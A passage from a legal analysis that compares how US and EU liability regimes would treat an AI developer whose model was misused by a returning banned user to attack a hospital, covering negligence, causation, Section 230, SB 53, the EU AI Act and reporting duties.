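| Design defect (US) | In many states, would a reasonable alternative design have reduced the risk? | How much the card check costs and how well it works | The victim; in California, the developer must justify a design that caused injury | Evidence that the design was safe |
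| Aiding a wrong | Did the developer consciously take part in the attack? | Whether staff knew what he was doing and helped | The victim | Evidence that it tried to stop him |
| Section 230 | Did somebody else provide the information? | The chat log | The developer | Nothing, because it requires no precautions |
| A safe harbor modeled on section 512 | Did the developer reasonably carry out a policy against repeat offenders? | Records of bans and returning users | The developer | Protection from damages |
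| California's SB 53 | Did the developer follow its own framework? | The wording of the promise and what staff did | The state | No penalty, but no protection from victims |
| Illinois SB 3444 (not enacted) | Did it publish the documents, follow its protocol until release and avoid recklessness? | The size of the disaster | The developer | Nothing here, because the attack is too small |
| US consumer protection | Did the developer deceive consumers or treat them unfairly? | Its public claims compared with its practice | The government | A good answer to a charge of deception |
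| EU AI Act | Did the developer adequately reduce systemic risks? | Its test results and risk report | The developer must justify its decision to the regulator | Simpler supervision; the regulator considers it when setting a fine |
| EU product liability | Was the model less safe than people are entitled to expect? | Logs and tests that the court orders it to disclose | The victim, with help from presumptions | It avoids one ground for presuming a defect |
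| Ohio's data-breach defense | Did the hospital follow a recognized security program? | The hospital's security records | The hospital | A defense for the hospital if patients sue over stolen data |

The patient's family has the best negligence claim. If the death counts as a $10 million loss, the attack did $30 million in harm. The Hand formula would then require the card check if the check cut the yearly chance of such an attack by about 0.7 percentage points. The hospital may recover nothing, because its loss is mainly financial. Even if a court allows its claim, the hospital's own poor security could reduce its damages, much as the barge owner's missing attendant did in *Carroll Towing*.

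Causation would be hard for the family to prove, because the attacker could have bought a prepaid card or used an open-weight model. The family would also have to show that the patient would probably have survived a shorter journey. After an attack on a Düsseldorf hospital in 2020, German prosecutors investigated a patient's death but could not establish that the delay had caused it.

A judge may accept weaker evidence of causation from the family if the evidence of carelessness is strong, as Ramakrishnan says American courts often do. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), the Second Circuit held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. This rule would help the family link the missing card check to the attack, since the check is meant to keep out people like this man,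 but it would help less with the ambulance.

In a design-defect case, the developer would object that its account checks belong to a service, not the model. The family could cite the *Garcia* ruling, which let a claim about missing age checks continue. A claim for aiding the attack would probably fail, because unread flags are not evidence that anyone chose to help. Section 230 would probably not protect the developer if the model wrote the attacker's instructions or code.

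Under SB 53, California could seek up to $1 million for the broken promise if the framework covered this kind of attack. In Europe, the developer would have ten days after learning of its model's involvement to report the death to the AI Office. The patient's family could sue under the product liability directive, but the hospital could not. The platform rules that Britain and the EU applied to Grok would not help either of them, because the harm came from a break-in, not from anything posted online.

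### Where the regimes agree and conflict

None of these regimes requires a developer to stop every criminal. In most of them, this developer would have been much better off if an employee had read the first flag and closed the account that day. A ban on hacking in its terms of use would make almost no difference.

A developer is safer under the law of aiding if nobody read the flags, but in a negligence case, ignoring them is itself evidence of carelessness. Since aiding is so hard to prove, a developer would normally do better to review its flags and act on them. If it reviews them and does nothing, its knowledge counts against it under the law of aiding and its inaction counts against it in negligence.

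These standards also conflict over whether a developer's promises matter. SB 53 penalizes the developer only because it had promised to keep banned users out. A court applying negligence law would ask why the developer lacked a check that two competitors had, regardless of what it had promised. Signatories to the EU's code are expected to manage the risk of a large-scale cyberattack, regardless of what their earlier frameworks said.

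Negligence and design-defect law also take into account the harm of blocking honest security testers, whose questions look much like the attacker's. Compliance with SB 53 depends only on whether the company did what it promised, so a developer that had promised an excessively strict filter could be penalized for loosening it before changing the framework.

American and EU rules conflict most sharply over written records. American discovery gives the developer a reason not to investigate how the man got back in, while the EU's code requires a signatory to report what went wrong and how the attacker got past its safeguards. The American rule on later fixes may keep evidence of the new card check from a jury, but it would not necessarily exclude the European report. A developer that sells its model in both places may therefore have to write a report that its American lawyers would advise against.
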